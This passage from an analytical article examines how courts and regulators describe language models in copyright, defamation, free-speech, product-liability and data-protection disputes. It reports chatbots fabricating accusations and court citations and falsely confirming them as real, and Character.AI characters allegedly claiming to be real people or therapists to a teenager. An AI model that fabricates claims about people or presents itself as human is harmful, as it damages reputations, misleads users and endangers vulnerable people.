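The evidence probably mattered most. Getty would still have lost under the Munich test, because nobody had recovered one of its pictures from the model. GEMA would have had a good chance of winning under the London test, since the form of storage doesn't matter under English law. But OpenAI would have had more room to argue that a set of probabilities does not "contain" a song. Taylor Wessing also thinks the difference in proof appears decisive.

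Smith worded her conclusion more broadly than the evidence required. She wrote that by the end of training "the model does not store any of those works", which sounds like the strong version of claim 4b. Her reasoning relied on this statement, but the result would have been the same without it because Getty had not proved memorisation. The statement fits the evidence for the works in the case. A later defendant would be mistaken to quote it as a general fact about AI models, because Getty's failure to prove memorisation has no bearing on a model that can write out a whole book. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

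### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on whether a model can be a copy. Its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, comes from Hungary and concerns a news story about dolphins.

In July 2023, one of the Hungarian news sites run by Like Company reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) writes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that when a user asked Google's chatbot for a summary, it described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also mentioned critics who feared for the animals. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, because a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

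Like Company relies on the right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in its articles. The CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) lists the Hungarian court's four questions about this right. One includes claim 1 almost word for word: if a chatbot's answer makes an article available to the public, does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word from patterns it has observed? In another, the court asks whether training such a model counts as reproduction.

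Several scholars thought the case was poorly suited to deciding these issues. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, called the reference "factually murky" and urged the judges to make sure they understood both next-token prediction and retrieval. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the link between the training question and the facts of the case "spurious at best". If the chatbot fetched the article when the user asked for it, the words were in its input, so it mattered little whether the weights also held them.

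At the hearing in March 2026, Google said its chatbot constructs text probabilistically, and the judges asked about memorisation. Andres Guadamuz, a law lecturer at the University of Sussex who followed the hearing, complained that training and retrieval were being confused. His article *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (2026) mainly criticises a line of questions from Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules.

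Google, which has an interest in how scholars describe the technology, funded one academic study of the case. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) argued that individual users are responsible for what a chatbot writes, much as OpenAI had argued in Munich. Guadamuz was the study's corresponding author. The funding doesn't make his complaint wrong, and the European Copyright Society, which takes no funding from interested parties, raised a similar concern. But the sources that make this argument are not all independent of Google.

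Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that he found no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He therefore advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training, but added that the exception for text and data mining generally allows companies to train on protected works.

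For the chatbot's answers, he proposed that the use of an article can infringe the publisher's right in either of two situations:

- the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall
- the answer reuses the article's wording and structure so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original

The publisher's right does not cover facts, so a chatbot may report that a singer wants to import dolphins. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably does not infringe under this test. The publisher, Like Company, has no paywall on its site, and the chatbot invented the pool, so it cannot have copied that detail from the article. In the Munich case, however, the model's additions did not help OpenAI, because the lyrics around them were still recognisable.

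The Hungarian court's question includes the next-word account, but neither condition in Szpunar's proposed test depends on how the software chooses its words. A person who copied an article closely would be in the same position as a program that predicted it one token at a time. The press release uses a mildly humanising description, in which language models can "understand" language, though it puts the word in quotation marks.

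The full text of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) has a separate part on the trained model. He includes this part among the matters he calls hypothetical, and he warns that some of his views on them are provisional. Therefore, even if the judges follow his advice, their ruling will not settle whether memorised lyrics in a model are a copy. The opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating after he delivered it.

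### "Compressed copies" in American pleadings

American plaintiffs have argued since 2023 that models contain copies. In January 2023, three artists, including the illustrator Sarah Andersen, sued Stability AI and other companies. They alleged that Stable Diffusion held compressed copies of its training images and combined them into new pictures, like a collage. This is the strong version of claim 4a, which cannot be true of all the training images.

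In October 2023 the judge, William Orrick, dismissed most of the complaint and told the artists to explain what they meant by compressed copies. Their revised complaint quoted Emad Mostaque's remark about compressing two billion images into one small file. In August 2024 Orrick let the main copyright claims go ahead. He wrote that they could survive at that stage even if the model held the works only as mathematical representations.

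This is one of the few cases in which an exaggerated account may have affected a decision. Orrick referred to Mostaque's remark, which a reader could easily take to mean that the file contained every image. But the artists had also cited research in which computer scientists extracted training images from such models, which gave the claim independent support. At this stage of an American lawsuit, a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so Orrick did not find that the model contained anyone's pictures.

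A broader theory failed. Several authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey, sued Meta, arguing that its Llama models were adaptations of their books because the models could not work without the expression extracted from those books. In November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria called this argument "nonsensical". Other courts have dismissed claims that everything a model produces is an adaptation of everything in its training data, most recently in May 2026 in a case against the music company Uncharted Labs.

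These claims failed on a point of law, so the defeats don't support claim 4b. Lemley and Cooper explain that an adaptation infringes in American law only if its protected expression is substantially similar to that of the original. A model can be trained on a book without resembling it. They report that no American court has answered the separate question of whether a memorised book in the weights is a copy.

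### Does a model learn as a schoolchild does?

The comparison with human learning played a clearer role in two rulings from June 2025. Both cases concerned books, and the federal court in San Francisco decided them under fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts judge fair use by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

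In Bartz v Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. He compared the model to a person who reads the classics, memorises them and then writes in a blend of their styles, which copyright law allows. The authors who sued also feared that the model would flood the market with competing books. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

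Alsup also wrote that his order "takes for granted" that Claude kept compressed copies of the authors' works, as they had argued. He still found the training fair, in part because the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users. The dispute between claims 4a and 4b therefore made no difference to this part of the ruling. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, but that was over pirated books in its library.

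Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in Kadrey v Meta. He thought teaching a child to write was nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He considered the effect on the market the most important factor, but Meta won because the authors had offered no good evidence that its models harmed their sales.

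The two cases come close to a test of whether a judge's account of how a model works changes the outcome. Two judges of the same court considered similar facts. Alsup accepted the comparison with a human learner and Chhabria did not, yet both ruled for the AI company. The comparison did affect their reasoning. Under Alsup's approach, evidence that AI-written books displace human ones would count for little, while under Chhabria's it could win the case for the authors.

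Research on circuits or world models cannot settle the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria, because Chhabria objects to the scale of what a model produces, and that objection would apply equally to a model that learned exactly as a child does. Another difference that matters to copyright law is that anyone can duplicate and sell a file of weights, but not a person who has memorised a novel. Alsup's comparison therefore works better as an argument about training than as an argument about the finished model.

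Memorisation also came up in Kadrey, but only as a matter of evidence. Taylor Wessing quotes Chhabria's finding that an expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract text. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read those books. This fits later measurements, which showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The same finding would have been badly wrong for the first Harry Potter book, whose author, J. K. Rowling, was not a plaintiff.

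### Metaphors that are also technical terms

Several scholars blame the vocabulary used to describe AI systems for disagreements among lawyers and judges. Michiel Smit's *Metaphors We Judge (AI) By*, a 2026 article in an intellectual property journal, analyses the rhetoric of copyright disputes over AI. Lemley and Cooper cite it for the point that many machine learning terms have a precise technical meaning but also suggest something familiar. For example, "memorisation" suggests a student before an exam, "compression" suggests a ZIP file, and "training" suggests a teacher with a class.

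Some critics want the law to drop terms such as "memorisation" and "compression". Aline Larroyed's *The Fallacy of the File* (2025) argues that the idea of memorisation misleads copyright law because a model does not store files. Matthew Sag, another legal scholar, objects to "compression" because it makes people think of MP3s. Guadamuz writes in TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* that the case against trained models assumes they are "more like storage devices" that distribute copies to their users.

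Lemley and Cooper agree that the everyday pictures are misleading but reject the conclusion. Showing that the weights are unlike a ZIP file refutes that comparison, but it doesn't refute the measurements of memorised books. They add that legal terms such as "fair use", "transformative" and even "copy" also mislead people who don't know their legal definitions, and lawyers explain these terms instead of abandoning them.

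Lemley and Cooper call "statistical correlations" a high-level gloss that is correct but too simple. It sounds more neutral than "compressed copies" because it contains no obvious metaphor, but it can mislead a judge just as much, by suggesting that a model cannot retain any particular book after training. Both descriptions mislead much less when a lawyer has to apply them to a specific work and a specific model, as GEMA did and Getty could not.

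The cases give only limited support to the idea that metaphors decide copyright disputes. The Munich court said the choice of description was irrelevant, Alsup assumed the more damaging description was true and still ruled for Anthropic on training, and Smith had a separate reason to rule for Stability. Orrick's decision to let the artists' case continue is the best example of a ruling in which a metaphor may have mattered.

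### When a court might find a copy

Lemley and Cooper also try to predict what American courts will do with memorised works. According to the article's disclosure, Lemley used to represent the defendants in Andersen, Kadrey and Bartz. By July 2026 he no longer worked for any clients. The prediction is unfavourable to those companies because it implies that at least one Llama model contains copies of famous novels.

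The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", so that people can perceive it directly or with a machine. Computer files qualify. But under the Act, a work is fixed only if its author authorised the fixation. Taken literally, this would mean that no unauthorised copy could exist. Courts have ignored the problem, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that the Act's wording alone cannot decide a hard case.

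Older technologies provide some guidance. A JPEG loses detail, but it produces the same picture every time, and nobody doubts that it is a partial copy. One appeals court has held that a garden is too changeable to be fixed, though Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far. In the video game *No Man's Sky*, an algorithm generates each planet when a player arrives. Lemley and Cooper expect that a court would not treat all the planets a player might visit as already fixed in the game.

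Their most useful comparison is with Microsoft Word. The program contains every letter of *Hamlet*, but it does not contain *Hamlet*, because a user has to type in the whole play to get it out. With an ordinary file, the name is enough. Lemley and Cooper therefore look at how much a user has to supply before the work appears, and sort works into three groups:

| How the model responds | Example | Is there a copy in the model? |
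|---|---|---|
| It reproduces the work reliably from a short prompt | *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B | Probably |
| It reproduces substantial parts only in some of many attempts | Less strongly memorised works | Hard to say |
| It does not reproduce the work after thousands of attempts | *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B | No, as far as current methods can show |

The middle group is difficult because a model that produces a passage once in 1,000 tries produces something else the other 999 times. A court that found a copy of the passage in the weights might have to say that they also contain copies of 999 texts that nobody has ever written. Lemley and Cooper note, however, that this group may be smaller than it looks. A search method that always gives the same result can often recover a passage that random sampling rarely produces, because every alternative is even less likely.

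The Munich court left open how memorisation works, but a court could not do so for works in the middle group. It would have to decide whether to count random samples, systematic searches or only the prompts that an ordinary user might type. Each choice would produce a different list of copied works for the same weights.

The test's main weakness is that a new extraction method could turn a lawful model into an infringing copy, even though its weights had not changed. Lemley and Cooper call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest possible changes to the law, but they present the test as the most likely outcome under the current statute.

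The consequences would be greatest for companies that publish their weights. OpenAI can filter its chatbot's answers, but Meta cannot do this for copies of Llama that other people have downloaded. If a court decided that Llama's weights contain *Harry Potter*, everyone who downloaded them would have made a copy of the book, and their best remaining defence would be that this copy was also fair use.

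## Liability and free speech cases: what kind of thing is a chatbot's answer?

In the copyright cases, judges had to decide what a model contains. When a chatbot's answer harms someone, they have to decide whether to treat the answer as a statement of fact, protected speech or the output of a faulty product. Lawyers on both sides describe how language models work in whatever way supports the label they want. *The Listener's First Amendment* divides these lawsuits into those over what a chatbot told the person suing and those over what it told someone else about that person.

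### A false accusation in Georgia

Mark Walters hosts American radio programmes about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes two chats. In the first, Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. In the second, he gave only a web address. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access, but when Riehl persisted, it summarised an invented case and then named Walters as a treasurer accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

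The chats differed because the model had the complaint in its input in the first, but only the address and its weights in the second, and its training data ended in 2021. The next day Riehl and Walters entered the same prompts again, and ChatGPT did not mention Walters. The same prompt can produce different answers because each answer is a random draw from the model's probabilities.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and both sides relied on the same description of the technology. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023), OpenAI argued that, by its nature, "AI-generated content is probabilistic and not always factual", and doubted that software "makes" statements at all. OpenAI's expert later explained that ChatGPT generates text "by predicting what words will come next". In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for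 Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) replied that OpenAI therefore knew its product would invent things. He compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who starts every story by saying it may not be true.

| Legal question | OpenAI's argument | Walters's argument | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a reader take the answer as fact? | Predicted text can be wrong, and users were warned | OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, not as fiction | Not a reader in Riehl's position |
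| Was OpenAI negligent? | Nobody can prevent every error | OpenAI released a system that it knew would make false statements | No, knowing that errors can happen is not enough |
| Did OpenAI know the answer was false, or recklessly ignore the risk? | No employee saw it before Riehl did | A company should not escape liability because a machine does the writing | No, OpenAI had worked to reduce errors |

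Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 on several grounds, each enough to decide the case. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes her reasoning at length. Riehl had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, and was asking about a lawsuit newer than its training data. On negligence, Cason held that Walters's argument would make a company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters had also admitted that the answer did him no harm.

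The ruling did not depend on an error about language models. Cason needed only the weak version of claim 3, that fluent output can be false, and Walters would have lost even without that claim because he had no damages to recover.

Her reasoning about the reader is open to question. Riehl testified that he found the answer "very convincing" and that for a time he suspected Walters. He also disbelieved ChatGPT's correct statement that it had no internet access, because its other answers implied that it did. A warning is less useful when the product contradicts it. Goldman points out that if disclaimers prevent liability, courts have little left to decide in such lawsuits. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects the argument to become harder to sustain as people trust chatbots more.

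Describing how ChatGPT works also proves less than OpenAI's lawyers suggested. The accurate summary in the first chat came from next-token prediction too, so a reader can't tell from the mechanism alone whether a particular answer should be read as a statement of fact.

### Does a truth signal amount to knowledge?

In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The strong version of claim 3 seems to help the defendant, because if nothing inside the model distinguishes true statements from false ones, it is hard to argue that the model knew the statement was false.

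But the legal question is what people knew. OpenAI argued that Walters had to identify someone at the company who was aware of the answer and aware that it was probably false. Even if researchers could show that the model's activations marked the accusation as false, that would not mean any employee knew it was false, just as a fault code in a car's computer doesn't mean that the manufacturer has read it.

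A truth signal could matter more to negligence, which depends on what a careful company would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that checking the accuracy of answers as ChatGPT produces them is not technically feasible. A claimant could reply that a probe might flag invented accusations. That argument has only limited support so far, since probes trained on ordinary facts were poor at detecting sycophantic lies. A claimant would need to show that a detector worked on invented accusations at a reasonable cost.

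Claimants may find it easier to argue that the model should have declined to answer. Later in 2025, OpenAI publicly described hallucinations as avoidable, because a model can say that it doesn't know. That gives claimants a specific precaution to ask about, though it does not contradict OpenAI's expert, who testified that nobody can predict and prevent every error. Walters offered no expert evidence on what a careful developer would do.

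The argument that a chatbot "only predicts words" can therefore help a defendant show that no person knew of a particular falsehood, or help a claimant show that the company could foresee falsehoods in general. Walters lost on the second point because Cason required evidence that OpenAI had fallen below a standard of care, and foreseeable error alone was not enough to show that.

### Accusations with a wider audience

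Later claimants had stronger facts than Walters. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, so no court ruled on whether the answer was defamatory. Starbuck sued Google over similar falsehoods in October. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI-generated search summary that wrongly reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Unlike Walters, the company says it lost business.

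In September 2025, the Regional Court in Hamburg, Germany, granted a preliminary injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, had falsely written on the social network X that the campaign group Campact was funded with taxpayers' money. The court treated this as a factual claim for which xAI was responsible. The outcome probably differed from the one in Georgia more because of the law and the facts than because the courts viewed language models differently. Campact wanted to stop a false public statement, while Walters wanted damages for a private one that its only reader had checked.

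Someone in Walters's position would face further difficulties under English law. According to Tedone, a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, which is hard if the only person who saw the statement did not believe it. English courts would also have to decide who, if anyone, publishes an answer that a chatbot generates for one user.

### "Words strung together by an LLM"

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of her claims. Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 order is an exhibit to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025),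 given before a Senate committee.

Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller in an earlier case could defend the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. Its lawyers compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that they had to explain how the two were alike, and had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

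Conway treated speech as something that expresses ideas, and looked for a human choice behind the output. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts supporting a certain position, the algorithm carries out their choice. Barrett asked whether the same is true if they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

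Some news reports misreported this refusal to decide as a decision. Courthouse News reported that Conway "said" large language models are not speech, and TechSpot's headline, *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected*, made a similar claim. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), which criticised the ruling, was more careful, saying the answer "might be no".

Conway's phrase sounds like the strong version of claim 1. FIRE, a free-speech organisation supporting an attempt to appeal before trial, objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the phrase presumes the output isn't expressive. The wording is slanted, but Conway's argument doesn't depend on it, because the question about human choice would be the same if the model planned every sentence in advance.

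### Whose intention counts?

Other organisations gave the court different accounts of where expression might come from. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that the output lacks human intent and comes from "statistical methods applied to training data". EFF, a digital rights group, warned that treating a chatbot as "a thinking, speaking robot" leads people to overlook the choices of its makers and users. It also stressed users' right to receive information.

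Interpretability research has little bearing on most of these arguments. If speech requires a human intention, a model's activations cannot supply one, and if the user's right to receive ideas is enough, the model needs no intention. The research would matter only to an argument that the output cannot express ideas because the model does not represent any. The tracing experiments on Claude contradict that premise in some cases, but they do not show that Claude intended to communicate anything, which Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires.

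A court would have to examine how much control developers and users have over a chatbot's output. The way companies build chatbots is more relevant to that question than the explanation that "it predicts the next word," which gives no information about control. Post-training reflects developers' decisions about what a chatbot should write, and users create many of the characters on Character.AI. These are human choices, though they may be too distant from a particular sentence for it to count as the developer's or user's message.

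### A product designed to seem human

Conway also ruled that Character.AI could be a product. American law can hold manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent. She separated the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Product liability law could apply to the extent that her claims arose from these design features. Conway let every claim against the remaining defendants go forward except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

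The alleged harm here included a humanising account of the chatbot. According to the complaint, many characters insisted that they were real people, and some presented themselves as therapists. Garcia alleged that her son believed the characters were real, and Conway accepted that this was enough to support a claim of deceptive practices. The characters' alleged statements went further than claim 5, because they denied that there was a machine at all.

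The complaint also made an argument close to the warning about readers in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which most people forgot. In this case that warning mattered more than the paper's claim about what models compute. Garcia alleged that the human-like design led Sewell to ascribe "too much meaning to the text", although the characters are not accountable for what they say. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, later gave Garcia's lawyers a declaration that she had warned colleagues at Google in 2020 of "extreme harms" from releasing language models to the public. Conway had already found in the order that employees' research on such dangers could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective.

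A ruling that the output was speech would have strengthened the defence against claims about what the characters wrote, but probably not against the complaint about age checks. Conway left the question open, so both sides could have presented evidence on it later, but they agreed to settle in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed the order.

### A search engine that wasn't one

Mata v Avianca, a 2023 injury case against an airline in New York, is the clearest example of a mistaken idea about a language model causing trouble in court. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, used ChatGPT for research and helped prepare a brief that cited six cases that did not exist. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (Fagan, 2025) quotes the later explanation that Schwartz thought he was using "a new, state-of-the-art search engine".

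This is the database idea, the most popular answer in the Searchlight poll, and it is close to claim 4a. Someone who believes it will expect a citation to exist, because a search engine can only return documents it has found. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. Riehl also tried to check, and got the answer that the invented complaint appeared to be genuine.

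The misconception explains why Schwartz trusted the citations, but it did not decide the penalty. Lawyers must check their sources wherever they find them, and the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 in total, largely because they kept standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

Legal writers who reject the search engine comparison can introduce another error. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) told readers that ChatGPT is not a search engine but predicts "text the user would like to see". That describes post-training better than pretraining. Fagan writes that a model asked for a routine legal letter returns "the average" one, which is one of the six misconceptions Lin lists. Fagan does warn in a footnote against taking the claim too literally.

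### Judge Newsom's experiments with ordinary meaning

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in Atlanta, saw next-word prediction as a reason to consult language models. In Snell v United Specialty Insurance (2024), one question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Courts usually give such words their ordinary meaning, which they often look up in dictionaries. Newsom put the question to ChatGPT, and its answer was yes. In a separate opinion, he suggested that models could help because they learn from huge amounts of everyday writing, so their predictions should reflect how people use words.

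This argument relies on the weak version of claim 1 and fits a base model fairly well. It fits ChatGPT less well, because after post-training its probabilities are no longer simply forecasts of what people write. A fluent definition also doesn't measure how people use a word. To measure that, a judge would need to compare the probabilities a base model gives to different uses of the word, or consult a collection of real texts.

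Newsom dealt with a different problem in United States v Deleon later that year. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the judges had to decide whether this "physically restrained" the victim. Newsom asked three chatbots, ten times each, what the phrase ordinarily means. The answers varied in wording but shared a common core. Repeating the question was a sensible precaution, but it cannot remove a bias that post-training has built into all the answers.

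Neither experiment changed the outcome of its case. The landscaper in Snell lost because of what he had written in his insurance application. In Deleon, the judges had to follow an earlier decision, although Newsom thought it was wrong about what the phrase meant.

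## Data protection: does a model contain personal data?

In Europe, someone in Mark Walters's position can complain to a data protection authority instead of suing for defamation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It gives people the right to see such data, correct it and demand its erasure. Regulators agree that these rights can apply to what a chatbot writes about someone. Whether they also apply to the model's weights depends on whether the weights contain personal data, so the dispute over claim 4b matters here too.

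### The Hamburg argument

The firmest "no" comes from the Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the German city's data protection authority (DPA). It builds a legal conclusion on an account of how models process text:

1. A tokenizer splits text into tokens before it reaches the model. The name in "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
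2. The weights hold relations between tokens. For example, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would make "Mühe" (effort). Training loses the references to particular people.
3. Data is personal only if it relates to a person, and neither a fragment such as "ller" nor its relation to "Mü" does.
4. A language model therefore stores no personal data, and storing a model is not processing personal data.
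5. Rights of access, correction and erasure therefore apply only to a system's input and output. A company may also lawfully use a model that its developer trained unlawfully.

Step 1 is true but proves little. Computers store every document as numbers that stand for small units of text, and a hospital's files still contain personal data about its patients.

Step 2 is right about "Mü" and "ller", but a model's probability for a token depends on all the text before it, and not only on the previous fragment. Suppose a model has read Tom Cruise's birth date many times and has never read anything about Mia Müller. With invented probabilities, and with each part of the date as one token, it might predict:

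| Next token | After "Tom Cruise was born on" | After "Mia Müller was born on" |
|---|---|---|
| July | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 1962 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Whole date | 0.88 | 0.000024 |

The date's tokens are the same in both columns, and none of them relates to anyone by itself. But the model gives the whole date a probability of 88 per cent after one name and about 1 in 42,000 after the other. That difference is information about Tom Cruise, and since it isn't in the prompt, it must be in the weights. Step 2 is therefore wrong about facts that a model has learned this well. Step 3 fails because a sequence can relate to a person even if none of its parts does.

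This test is also easier to meet than the one in copyright cases, because the GDPR covers information in any wording, while a songwriter has to show a near-exact copy of the lyrics. A model may contain a person's birth date learned from a thousand articles without having memorised any of them.

The Hamburg DPA stresses that nobody can fully reconstruct the training data from a model. In a footnote, it rejects comparing a model to an encrypted file, because no key restores the whole text. Both points are correct about the training data as a whole, but a person who asks for erasure cares about only a few facts in it.

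The paper also addresses the objection that researchers have extracted personal data from models. It replies that some matches could be coincidence, and that EU case law counts only lawful means of identification that don't take disproportionate effort. One research team spent only 200 dollars on queries, but according to the paper, that figure leaves out the team's expertise and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

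The argument about effort is reasonable for private people, because a stranger who gets a private person's address from a model usually can't tell whether it is real or invented. The argument fails for Tom Cruise, whose birthday anyone can get simply by asking, and for people who ask about themselves, who can check the answer from memory. Effort also varies with the model and the person, so the argument doesn't show that language models in general store no personal data. That conclusion needs steps 2 and 3, which amount to the strong version of claim 4b.

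The Hamburg paper still advises companies to install filters against extraction, and it is not a decision against anyone. Its view was not unusual at the time. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes similar guidance from Denmark's authority in 2023, which treated a model as merely the result of processing personal data. The press made the Hamburg paper sound more technical than it was. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported a finding that models "don't memorize" names and birth dates, but the paper had acknowledged that models sometimes reproduce training data and disputed the legal consequences.

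### A test based on extraction

National authorities had no common position, so in September 2024 the Irish one asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates them, for an opinion. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) came that December. The Board decided that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data, given the means that people could reasonably be expected to use:

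- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident

According to the opinion, personal data may be "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects. "Absorbed" is vague, but that matters little because the test concerns what people can get out of the model. The Munich court took a similar approach to song lyrics.

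Read literally, the standard is so strict that a general-purpose model could fail it because of one celebrity's birthday. But the result also depends on who has access to the model. The Board says authorities might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had already argued that the prompt is the means of identification, and that how likely anyone is to use it depends on the application.

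The EDPB says that if a model retains personal data, unlawful training may affect whether its later use is lawful, and a company using another developer's model should check how the developer trained it. The Hamburg paper, by contrast, had said that the developer's violations did not affect such companies. Both bodies were interpreting the same regulation, so their disagreement is evidence that an account of how models work can change a legal conclusion, and it is stronger evidence than a quotation.

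### California's "abstract digital formats"

California's AB 1008, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, amended the state's privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". An earlier version of the bill, in a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, gave "the model weights of artificial neural networks" as an example. The version in a July memo from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2024), instead mentioned AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", and this wording became law.

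The change matters because a chatbot with a search tool can output a birth date that its weights don't contain. The law is therefore unclear on claim 4b, although it lists AI systems next to compressed and encrypted files. A coalition that included the technology industry group CCIA (2024) called this description of AI systems "inaccurate and misleading" in a letter asking for a veto.

| | Assumption about the weights | Legal consequence |
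|---|---|---|
| Hamburg DPA | They hold relations between tokens and nothing about individuals | The GDPR applies to inputs and outputs, not to the model |
| EDPB | They may hold personal data in mathematical form | The GDPR applies to the model unless its developer can show that it is anonymous |
| California | None is needed, because the law refers to what a system can output | Businesses may have to stop the system from outputting a person's data |

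According to Francis and colleagues, an analysis for California's legislators suggested four ways to comply with a deletion request: filtering the system's inputs and outputs, leaving the person out of the training data, fine-tuning the model, or changing its weights directly. If a filter is enough to comply, it makes little practical difference whether the weights contain the data. But a company that uses a filter has to keep the person's data in order to recognise and block it.

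### A wrong birth date and an invented murder

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that raise the question of what a company can correct. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, was about a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. OpenAI told him it could not correct the date. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could only block certain prompts.

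The second complaint, which noyb (2025) sent to Norway's data protection authority, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The crimes and the sentence were false, but ChatGPT got his home town and the number of his sons right. OpenAI sent him a standard reply. noyb asks the authority to fine OpenAI and to order the company to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model.

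The complaint relies on a version of the next-word account. It describes ChatGPT as calculating which words are statistically likely, and treats OpenAI's warning about the "probabilistic nature" of machine learning as an admission that the model cannot comply with the GDPR's accuracy rule. Walters made a similar argument in Georgia. But a probabilistic model can be highly reliable about some facts, and the rule requires OpenAI to take every reasonable step to correct errors, not to achieve perfect accuracy.

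The evidence in Holmen's case is also limited. The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noted that Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced the answer. noyb said that the memory function was off and that other accounts had produced the same false answer, but did not share evidence of this. ChatGPT later stopped producing the story, which noyb attributed to its new access to web search.

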